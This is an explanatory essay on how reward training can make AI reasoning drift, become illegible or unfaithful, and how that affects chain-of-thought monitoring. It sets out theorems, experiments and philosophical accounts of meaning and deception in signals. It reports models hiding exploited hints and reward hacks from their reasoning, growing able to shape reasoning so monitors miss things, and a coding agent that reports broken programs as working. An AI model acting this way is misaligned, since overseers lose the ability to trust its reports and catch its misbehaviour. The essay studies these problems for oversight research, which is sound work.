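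Current models also vary widely, both from one another and across tasks. GPT-5.6-luna disclosed the gap in only 4% of its incomplete reviews, about a tenth as often as Claude Opus 5 did. But in the robot-control tests, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra was more reliable than Opus 5. A model's record on one kind of report is therefore weak evidence about its honesty on another.

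## Does rewarding only the final answer change the language of reasoning?

Reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer. A coding agent looking for a bug, for example, writes guesses, abandoned fixes and plans for the next command in its chain of thought. RLVR rewards that text only for the result it leads to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that this kind of training treats the reasoning text much like the network's internal activity, which people can't read directly.

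Training still changes the text. In a common version of RLVR, the model attempts the same problem many times, and each update makes the attempts that beat the group's average more probable. That raises the probability of every word in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing. Suppose the model writes "check the log" in most attempts and "marinade the log" in a few, and both lead to working fixes equally often. On average, the reward favors neither phrase. But in a single batch, "marinade" may happen to appear in more than its share of successes, and it then becomes more common. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions would soon pull the model back toward "check", but a reward for the final answer won't.

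### Measuring the distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller measure drift by comparing a model's outputs with what people would write. For a prompt $x$, let $P^{HL}(z,y \mid x)$ be the probability that a person would write the reasoning $z$ followed by the answer $y$. The drift of a policy $\pi$ is its average KL divergence from that human distribution:

$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

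The definition of drift puts the human distribution first, so drift is large when the model gives very little probability to things people would write. A KL penalty puts the policy first and compares it with a reference model instead of with people. Nobody can compute the human distribution, but the proofs don't require computing it.

Sullivan and Koller represent a training run as a series of saved copies of a model. Under RLVR, the expected reward $R$ never falls from one copy to the next. Under supervised fine-tuning, the average loss on the training examples never rises. In these terms, their theorem that drift can grow without limit under RLVR is $\sup LD(\pi_{RLVR}) = \infty$. They prove two more:

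- Supervised fine-tuning does set an upper limit on drift: $\sup LD(\pi_{SFT}) \le \gamma < \infty$.
- Allowing more drift always allows a higher reward. For every limit $\epsilon$ there is a larger limit $\delta$ such that

$$\max_{LD(\pi)\le\delta} R(\pi) > \max_{LD(\pi)\le\epsilon} R(\pi)$$

To prove that RLVR sets no limit on drift, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that writes the text a person would be least likely to write, then gives the right answer. They mix the starting model with this one in growing proportions. The reward never falls, while drift grows without bound. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, so real training may stay far from this extreme.

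A model that fits its fine-tuning examples can drift only so far from them, because they include reasoning as well as answers. But the limit, $\gamma$, may be enormous. It grows with the largest ratio between how probable a text is among people and how probable it is in the training examples, and that ratio can be extremely large for long texts. A developer therefore can't use the theorems to predict which method will cause more drift in practice. Sullivan and Koller accept that some fine-tuning runs may drift further than RLVR on the same task.

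### Does better accuracy count as drift?

The theorem about drift and reward has the most serious implication if it means what it seems to mean. Sullivan and Koller take it to suggest that developers can't keep reasoning readable at the frontier without giving up performance. However, their measure covers the answers as well as the reasoning. The divergence for a single prompt splits into two parts:

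$$D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(z,y)\,\|\,\pi(z,y)\big) = D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(z)\,\|\,\pi(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P^{HL}}\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(y \mid z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid z)\big)\right]$$

The first term measures changes in the reasoning text. The second measures changes in the answers that follow a given text, and it can grow even if the reasoning stays the same.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and people choose the right one 60% of the time. A model writes the same reasoning as people, with the same probabilities, but chooses the right answer more often:

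| Model's accuracy | Drift in the reasoning text | Total drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0 | 1.18 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 2.09 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite |

People sometimes make mistakes, so by this measure a model that never makes any is infinitely far from human language. The proof relies only on this fact. It mixes the best model within the limit with a perfect one, which can write any reasoning, including ordinary human reasoning. If we measured drift in the reasoning text alone, the theorem would fail, because a model could come as close as we like to the maximum reward with no drift, at least in theory, where a model can be any probability distribution.

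Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They argue that most human reasoning about a problem people usually get wrong leads to a wrong answer. If a model keeps writing that reasoning but follows it with right answers, the reasoning must have come to mean something else, so changes in the answers are language drift too.

The reply is reasonable for a model like that, since a person who followed its reasoning would expect the wrong answer, though the words might also have kept their usual meaning and stopped determining the answer. But a model can also improve by writing good reasoning more often. Suppose one person in a hundred finds the correct argument, and the model writes that same argument, word for word, 99 times in a hundred. The model's drift is then 4.5 nats, even though any competent reader can follow the argument. The theorem therefore shows that a model that greatly outperforms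 people must produce a different mix of outputs than they do, but not that the better outputs must be harder to read.

### Thirty runs on school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested that trade-off experimentally, but they have compared the two kinds of training. They used three small models straight from pretraining, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with written solutions. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning, using different random seeds, for 30 runs in total. The models were weak enough that simple arithmetic could stand in for a difficult new task.

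To measure legibility, they cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other small language models then read each fragment, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer the first model would give. If the reasoning says that Sarah spends $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens, a reader should guess 16. A guess counted as right if it matched the first model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were copies of the first model from the other four seeds.

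The legibility figures in the table summarize the difference over all ten cuts. A negative number means that reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after fine-tuning:

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
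| Same, comparing copies of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to copies from other seeds | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Same, comparing copies of similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Llama and Gemma became less legible under RLVR than under fine-tuning, while Qwen barely differed. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to what each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but after answering one it would invent and answer others. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma had to find new ways of reasoning, which the researchers suggest brought new ways of writing.

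The pattern fits that explanation, but three models is a small sample, and Qwen differs from the other two in more ways than its head start. Training one model on both an easy task and a hard one would be a better test.

The comparison also leaves out the untrained models. Fine-tuning taught each model to imitate tidy human solutions, so part of the gap may come from fine-tuning making the reasoning clearer rather than from RLVR making it less clear. The test also favors reasoning that reveals its answer early. A solution that leaves its last calculation for the final line scores lower, even if every sentence is plain English. No human readers took part.

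Sullivan and Koller checked that the models were using their written reasoning to reach their answers. They note that they used only one dataset and that none of their models' reasoning became as hard to read as that of some frontier models.

### Odd wording in large models

The best-known case among large models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. They reported that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

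Sullivan and Koller see the drop in performance as consistent with their theorem. It may be, but the drop was small, and any extra demand on a model can reduce its performance on the main task. They also acknowledge that mixing languages may not be drift, since bilingual people do it too. A reader who knows English and Chinese could probably follow much of the text.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, studied 14 reasoning models. Most of them, though not Anthropic's Claude models, sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a readable answer. They wrote more of this illegible reasoning on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy dropped by 53%.

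That drop suggests that the unreadable text helped the model answer. But Jose also had the model attempt the same questions repeatedly, and the less readable attempts were no more likely to be right. Deleting parts of the text might itself hurt performance, because it leaves the model with a broken argument unlike anything it would normally write. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is also disputed, since some regular users find its reasoning easy to read.

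### Is it drift or shorthand?

When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, the model's reasoning included the line "Ear illusions." shortly before "Now final code steps:". OpenAI's earlier o3 also repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" where they made no obvious sense. Researchers disagree about what such text is.

Some compare the language of models' reasoning to the notes people keep on their phones, which make sense to the writer and to hardly anyone else. Models can write compactly. Sullivan and Koller give an example of "Claudish", the clipped style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. A programmer could learn this style in an afternoon. Sullivan and Koller also cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text into a form that people can't read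 but a model can, with little loss.

But shorthand should make the text shorter, and writing "disclaim" twice in a row doesn't. Others therefore think that the wording drifted because nothing constrained it, as in "marinade the log". A third possibility is that some of the text is a malfunction in which the model gets stuck in a loop.

More than one of these explanations may be true. Copies of o3 saved before its safety training mostly lack the long repetitions, but they already use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. So the repetitions probably came from later training, while the shifts in meaning appeared during training for capabilities. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a newer OpenAI coding model, describes a similar mixture. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made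 sense in context but were more common when the model was repeating itself.

Skeptics point out that the reasoning of other companies' models seems much easier to read than o3's, although some of those models have probably had more reinforcement learning. They attribute the oddities to one company's training methods, not to rewarding answers in general. This explanation is reasonable but hard to test from outside the companies. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable examples because R1-Zero was so hard to read. Anthropic has said that it applied reward directly to reasoning text in models before Claude 4.5, and that later models first learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. We can therefore infer little from these models' readable reasoning about what rewarding answers alone would have produced.

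### When readable reasoning leaves out what mattered

Legible reasoning can still be misleading. Suppose a coding agent finds the expected output in a test file and writes a program that prints it. Its chain of thought may discuss the algorithm in clear English and never mention the test file. Reasoning is faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. The garbled text that Jose studied might be faithful, if it contains the steps the model used.

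In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' reasoning faithfully reflects what led to their answers. They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint very likely caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

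Silence about a hint is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Suppose the model never mentions a hint it didn't use, and a reader starts out thinking there's a 50% chance that it used one. If Claude's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, so the reader's estimate falls only to 43%. For DeepSeek-R1, it falls to 38%.

The same researchers also tracked a model during training that rewarded only its answers. Its reasoning became more faithful at first, but the rate at which it mentioned the hints it used leveled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another. They then set up six training environments in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The model learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in five of the six environments its reasoning mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases.

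Rewarding the reasoning text for looking acceptable can make it less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's comparison of this with rewarding answers alone, from the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google looked at reward hacks, which are ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended. In a training run where the reward could depend on the reasoning text, the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reward couldn't depend on that text, the amount of talk about hacking stayed about the same. Both runs were small, but they are better evidence than a comparison between finished models.

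A model's reasoning can be worth reading even when it leaves a lot out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading it may be far more effective for catching misbehavior than looking only at actions and outputs. But this advantage seems to be shrinking. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

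### How much can a model do without writing it down?

Using a hint takes almost no work, so a model can easily do it without writing anything about it. But if a model can't finish a long calculation without written steps, those steps have to carry much of the information that leads to the answer, whether or not people can read them. The chain of thought is therefore most useful as evidence on problems the model can't solve without one.

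That range of problems is getting smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models math problems to solve without showing any work. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and don't measure how often Astra leaves important steps unwritten when it is free to write them.

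Rewarding final answers may not be the main reason the language of reasoning changes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in network design also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models' skill at predicting text correlates strongly with their ability to reason without writing the steps down. It also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal activity through the same layers several times before producing each token. If so, Astra can do more computation between tokens.

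Some of the loosening between reasoning text and answers would therefore probably happen even without RLVR.

### Can models shape their reasoning on request?

Reasoning text is more trustworthy if the model can't easily change it to suit a reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this ability, called controllability, by pairing questions from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Across 13 models, the share of reasoning that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often produced text acknowledging that they had broken the instruction, then continued to break it.

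Controllability also dropped when models reasoned for longer. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on math. Training on answers may strengthen whatever habits of reasoning lead to success, until an instruction about wording has little effect on them. That would make deliberate editing less likely, but it wouldn't make the reasoning faithful or easy to read. OpenAI acknowledges that low controllability doesn't guarantee that reasoning stays informative. The test is also indirect, because following a user's instruction about lowercase letters is very different from hiding a motive.

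Later results are less reassuring. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much more control over its reasoning than OpenAI's models, which nobody had noticed because the test didn't exist when it came out. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. The OLMo result seems to conflict with this, possibly because OLMo was one small model practicing math. Other tasks may reward a model for following detailed instructions, and that skill could carry over to its reasoning. Training can also push the other way, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for informative reasoning.

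AISI's pre-release tests show a similar trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that when AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones. The recent models still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words, so the reasoning from a coding agent's long debugging session is probably harder to shape than a few paragraphs about a short question. The test used explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

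## Has a drifted word become false, or changed its meaning?

Suppose a coding agent writes "works" after every task, but a fifth of its programs fail. We could say that a fifth of its reports are false, or that "works" has come to mean "the task is over" in its output, which would make every report true.

A statement can be false only if its meaning stays the same when the facts don't match it. Whether a drifted word is false or has changed its meaning affects the remedy. If the agent's reports are false, someone should correct the agent or stop relying on it. If the agent is using a new code, a reader can try to translate it. Translation works for the agent that reverses its two words, because swapping them back makes every report correct. It doesn't help with the agent that always writes "works", because the word then means only "the task is over", and the reader learns nothing about the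 program.

As with the vervets' leopard call, we can count a report as false only if its meaning comes from something besides the pattern of its use. Philosophers disagree about what that something is.

### Do words keep the reference they had?

Externalists hold that a word's history in a community determines what it refers to, whatever the speaker believes. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) imagine a student, Luke, whose only reading about the mathematician Peano is a sentence saying that he proved arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to leave a trail that spelled out the same sentence, they would not be saying anything.

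The text that models learn from has the same kind of history, so a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent its words from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models belong to our speech community in the way that reference requires. Koch goes further in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, arguing that many of the words models produce refer to the same things as ours.

Koch's argument covers names and some general terms, but "works" is neither. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* offers a simpler argument that applies to all words. If someone repeats the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with some grasp of its grammar but without understanding it, their words still mean "the dog barks". Models are also sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meaning.

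Green, who was not writing about reward training, remarks that one speaker, or a few, can't change a word's meaning by misusing it, though enough speakers can. "Beg the question" once meant only to assume a disputed premise, but so many people used it for "raise the question" that it now means that too. By this standard, "works" keeps its English meaning in a drifted agent's reports, so a report that something works is false if it doesn't.

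Two agents that learn together are a harder case, because they might count as a small community. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where people use the word "water" for a different substance that looks just like our water. Their word refers to that substance, not to ours. Similarly, "punk" could mean "child" when Lee's two translators use it, even though it doesn't in English.

### Can training give words a purpose?

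On functional views, a state represents something partly because of what selection or learning shaped it to do. Neurons in the visual cortex that have the function of detecting edges misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this view to language models. They doubt that next-token prediction is generally enough to connect a model's words to the world, because it is a task about text. But RLHF raters are often asked to reward truthful answers, and the paper argues that this gives the model the function of producing true statements. A false statement is then a failure by the model's own standard, even if the model rarely succeeds. Similarly, prey animals may raise many false alarms about predators, and each one still misrepresents the situation.

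This argument holds only where raters can tell true statements from false ones. Where they can't, training shapes words to win approval, as it did with the shopping assistant. A function learned on questions that raters could check might extend to questions they couldn't, but the argument doesn't show that it does.

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a functional view of content that doesn't require a rater. Once a sender and a receiver have settled into stable habits, a signal's functional content is the state in which the receiver's response to it leaves both better off than they would be without signals. If the receiver responds to every signal the same way, no signal has any functional content.

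### What if meaning is only a shift in probabilities?

Skyrms defines the informational content of a signal as a list with one number for each state, showing how far the signal moves that state's probability:

$$\left\langle \log_2\frac{P(s_1 \mid u)}{P(s_1)},\; \log_2\frac{P(s_2 \mid u)}{P(s_2)},\; \ldots \right\rangle$$

For the four reporters from the first section, whose programs work 80% of the time, the word "works" has these contents:

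| Reporter | Shift for "the program works" | Shift for "the program fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.32 | −∞ |
| Reversed | −∞ | +2.32 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Fallible but honest | +0.28 | −2.96 |

An entry of −∞ means the signal rules out that state. Skyrms lets a signal mean that one of the remaining states holds, so the reversed reporter's "works" means the program fails. The constant reporter's "works" has no content.

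Birch proves that no signal can be false on this account. To be false, a signal would have to rule out a state and yet sometimes occur in it. But if it ever occurs in that state, the state's probability given the signal is above zero, so the signal doesn't rule it out. The fallible reporter's "works" rules out nothing, so it contains no definite claim that could be wrong.

Birch rejects the obvious repair, which is to ignore small probabilities and let "works" mean that the program works if that is, say, 95% likely. His reasons go back to the philosopher Fred Dretske, and one is that the meanings of separate messages could not always be combined. Suppose the fallible reporter writes "works" for each of ten unrelated programs. Each is 97% likely to work, but the chance that all ten do is only 77%. The messages would then mean that each program works, but not that all ten do.

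Birch's solution is that a signal means what it would indicate at the nearest equilibrium where every state has its own signal. For the fallible reporter, that equilibrium is the accurate code, so "works" means what it does in English and is sometimes false. The constant reporter's word has no definite meaning if we count only the reporter's own habits, because they are equally far from the accurate code and the reversed one. Including a reader who interprets the word as English would make the accurate code nearer.

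### Could the outputs mean nothing at all?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only through the intentions of whoever uses them, and that language models lack such intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "That's a bat." Most people would judge her statement false because she meant the animal, even though the sentence is true if "bat" means a baseball bat.

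"Works" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the program runs without crashing or that it does what the user asked. If only an intention can settle which is meant, and the agent has none, its report is neither true nor false. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that context can often settle such questions. If a model writes about eating a kiwi, the surrounding words or the model's internal activity can show whether "kiwi" refers to the fruit or the bird.

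Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models write. A "false report" would then mean one that would be false if a person had written it, and the rate of such reports would be as useful as before.

### Three cases, five verdicts

The views differ most clearly on the reversed reporter, the constant reporter and the pair of agents that use true captions to send a private message. In the version of the agents' code described earlier, Mike wears a hat in both pictures, and the speaker uses "Mike has a hat" to tell the listener to pick the darker picture.

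| View | Reversed reporter: "works" | Constant reporter: "works", when the program fails | "Mike has a hat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community history | False | False | True, and about a hat |
| Function from training for truth | False, if raters could check it | False, if raters could check it | True, and about a hat |
| Function in a stable signaling system | Means "fails" to a reader who knows the code | No content | Means "pick the darker picture" |
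| Shift in probabilities | Means "fails" | No content | Means "the target is darker" |
| No meaning without intentions | Meaningless, but good evidence | Meaningless, and no evidence | Meaningless, but evidence to the trained listener |

The captions are the strangest case. Because both pictures show the hat, the caption doesn't change the probability that Mike is wearing one. On Skyrms's account, the information the caption carries therefore doesn't include its English meaning. The community view gives the right English meaning but leaves out everything the two agents are communicating. It would be reasonable to use both, the community view for what the words mean and Skyrms's account for what a listener can learn from them.

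### How can a signal mislead?

Skyrms looks at single occasions to explain how signals can deceive, which seems impossible if a signal's content is whatever it indicates. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A sender deceives if it systematically sends such signals and gains at the receiver's expense. The definition doesn't require intention, so it covers fireflies as well as people.

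Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that this counts too much as deceptive. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. The probability for each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is also empty, so a false possibility has become more probable, but you have learned something and nobody has misled you. The same shift occurs in the compromise-act game described earlier, where Skyrms calls the signal deceptive. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* also disagrees with Skyrms and classifies the signal as withholding information.

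Fallis and Lewis instead call a signal misleading if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. They call it deceptive if the sender also benefits in a way that explains why the signal keeps occurring. For a trained model, reward could be such a benefit. When the fallible reporter writes "works" about a broken program, the probability of failure falls from 20% to under 3%, which is misleading. On this definition, the report would also be deceptive if training had reinforced such reports, but not if it were an occasional slip.

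Under this definition, a mimic's signal can stop being deceptive once its victims adapt. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Once the males' responses have adapted, the flash indicates "mate or predator" in proportion to how often each sends it, so it no longer misleads anyone. Fallis and Lewis accept this consequence, though they agree that the signal seems deceptive. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether we should then call the flash the mating-or-luring signal. In a separate paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis propose a new account of content under which the mimic does deceive.

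Functional content allows for falsehood more directly. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives an example in which males signal their quality to females. A quarter of the males are high in quality. All of them send a costly signal, and so do a third of the low-quality males, so half the signals come from low-quality males. Females accept half of the males that signal. Both sides gain from acceptance only when the male is high in quality, so the signal means that he is high in quality. The arrangement is stable even though the signal is false half the time.

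Fallis and Lewis's test is as lenient on the constant reporter as on the firefly. The reporter always says "works", which leaves the probability of failure at 20%, so its report counts as uninformative but not misleading. By this test, an agent with no regard for the facts looks more innocent than an honest one that sometimes makes mistakes.

The verdict seems wrong because these probabilities describe the agent's actual habits, which a new user doesn't know. Someone used to reporters like the fallible one will read "works" and become 97% confident that a program works when the chance is only 80%. Gregory McWhirter proposed that deception arises when one sender uses a signal differently from the population that receivers have adapted to. Fallis and Lewis reject this as a definition of deception, but it does describe the position of a user who learned what "works" means from human programmers.

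### What changes for someone measuring drift?

Which reports count as errors depends on which view you take. Counting false statements means judging words by their ordinary English meanings. That is sensible if the reports are for ordinary users, but the count can't show whether training destroyed the information or only changed the words used to express it.

Choosing whether to call a drifted word false or say its meaning has changed doesn't change how often each word occurs in each state, so mutual information and likelihood ratios stay the same. It also doesn't change what happens to a user who reads the reports as English and releases broken programs.

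A researcher can therefore score the same reports twice, once by their English meaning and once by the best translation. The reversed reporter's score rises from 0% to 100%, while the constant reporter's stays at 80%. The researcher should work out the translation on one set of tasks and score the reports on another, because with enough different phrases, chance alone can produce what looks like a code.

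Both scores depend on recording the right states. A researcher who recorded only whether Mike had a hat would find that every caption was true and see no sign of a code, because the coded message was about how dark the picture was.

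## What does a KL penalty hold in place?

In RLHF, developers usually try to keep words from drifting in meaning with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used one, and Liu and colleagues still present it as part of the standard objective. The reference model writes ordinary English and reports its work with some accuracy, so a policy that stays close to it should do the same. The penalty mostly succeeds in keeping the English ordinary, but whether it keeps the reports accurate depends on what the reward favors.

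### The best policy under the penalty

For a prompt $x$, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the amount of reward that each nat of divergence costs. To find the best policy, we can put both terms under one average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

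The denominator doesn't sum to 1 over all outputs, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy affects only the second term, which is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

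In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that this formula works like Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. The posterior stays near the prior when $\beta$ is large and depends mostly on the reward when $\beta$ is small.

They use this reading to explain why the penalty preserves fluency and variety. If reward were the only goal, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Suppose an agent's best summary scores 0.91 and its second best scores 0.90. The best policy would always write the first without a penalty, but with a penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the reward raises the odds of the first over the second by only about 10%.

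A weak KL penalty may not preserve the variety of a model's outputs. In toy experiments with eight random base models, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that outputs became almost always valid while their variety fell toward zero, despite a KL term. One reason, given in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, is that the target $\pi^*$ can itself concentrate on a few outputs when $\beta$ is small.

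The "evidence" in this formula is about what the judge rewards, whereas evidence about whether a program works would usually give someone a more accurate opinion of the program. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy, and they distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. In the next example, training reaches its target exactly, but the target is wrong.

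### How half a nat can remove all the evidence

In this example, the reference model is the fallible but honest reporter. It writes "works" for 95% of working programs and 10% of broken ones. The rater can't see the code and scores "works" as 1 and "fails" as 0.

In both states, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing "works" by $e^{1/\beta}$. For a broken program with $\beta = 1$, the odds rise from 1/9 to about 0.30, so the probability of a false "works" rises from 10% to 23%. A reader who starts out 80% confident that the program works would end up as follows:

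| Policy | "Works" when the code works | "Works" when the code fails | Likelihood ratio of "works" | Reader's confidence after "works" | Divergence per report (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 97% | 0 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | 98% | 23% | 4.2 | 94% | 0.03 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.5$ | 99% | 45% | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 80% | 0.50 |

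At $\beta = 0.1$, the agent has nearly become the constant reporter. The divergence is small because the reference model already wrote "works" most of the time. An agent that always writes "works" diverges from the reference model by $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ nats when the program works and $-\ln 0.10 \approx 2.3$ nats when it doesn't. Since only a fifth of programs are broken, the average is about 0.5 nats. Always writing "works" also raises the average reward from 0.78 to 1. After the penalty, it therefore scores better than reporting as honestly as the reference model does whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.44.

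This result depends only on the gap between the two rewards, divided by $\beta$. Several of the training runs described below use a $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.05. At $\beta = 0.005$, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2.2 if a rater scored "works" only 0.01 higher than "fails". However, real training usually stops well before it reaches the best policy.

The penalty does preserve the ratio between the odds of "works" for a working program and for a broken one. It stays at 171 because the reward multiplies both odds by the same factor. This ratio equals the likelihood ratio of "works" multiplied by that of "fails" (how much more probable "fails" is for a broken program than for a working one), so as "works" becomes weaker evidence, "fails" becomes stronger. The likelihood ratio of "fails" rises from 18 to 40 at $\beta = 1$ and 78 at $\beta = 0.5$. As with the department head's request for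 a small budget, a report that goes against the sender's bias is more informative. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the agent reports "fails" for only about one broken program in 2,400, so the stronger evidence hardly helps.

In a long report, changing the verdict adds much less to the KL penalty than changing the style, because the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token. Suppose a report has 300 tokens and a new style adds 0.05 nats at each one. The total is 15 nats, thirty times the divergence from always giving the same verdict. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar argument about models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Every changed token adds to the penalty but only the final answer affects the reward, so changing the answer and leaving the reasoning alone earns the reward with the smallest penalty. The argument only compares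 penalties and doesn't follow a model through training.

Leaving something out can add even less KL divergence. If the reference model includes a warning in 20% of its reports, a policy that never includes it adds about 0.22 nats.

### What happens to text the reward doesn't score?

The penalty works much better when the reward is indifferent to the report. Suppose an agent writes code $c$ and then a report $u$, and only tests of the code affect the reward. The best policy is then

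$$\pi^*(c,u \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x,c)$$

so $\pi^*(u \mid x,c) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x,c)$. The agent writes better code, but for any given program it reports exactly as the reference model would. The same reasoning applies to a chain of thought if the reward depends only on the answer. Among attempts that reach the same answer, "marinade the log" would be no more common than it was in the reference model. If chance makes it more common during training, the penalty pulls it back.

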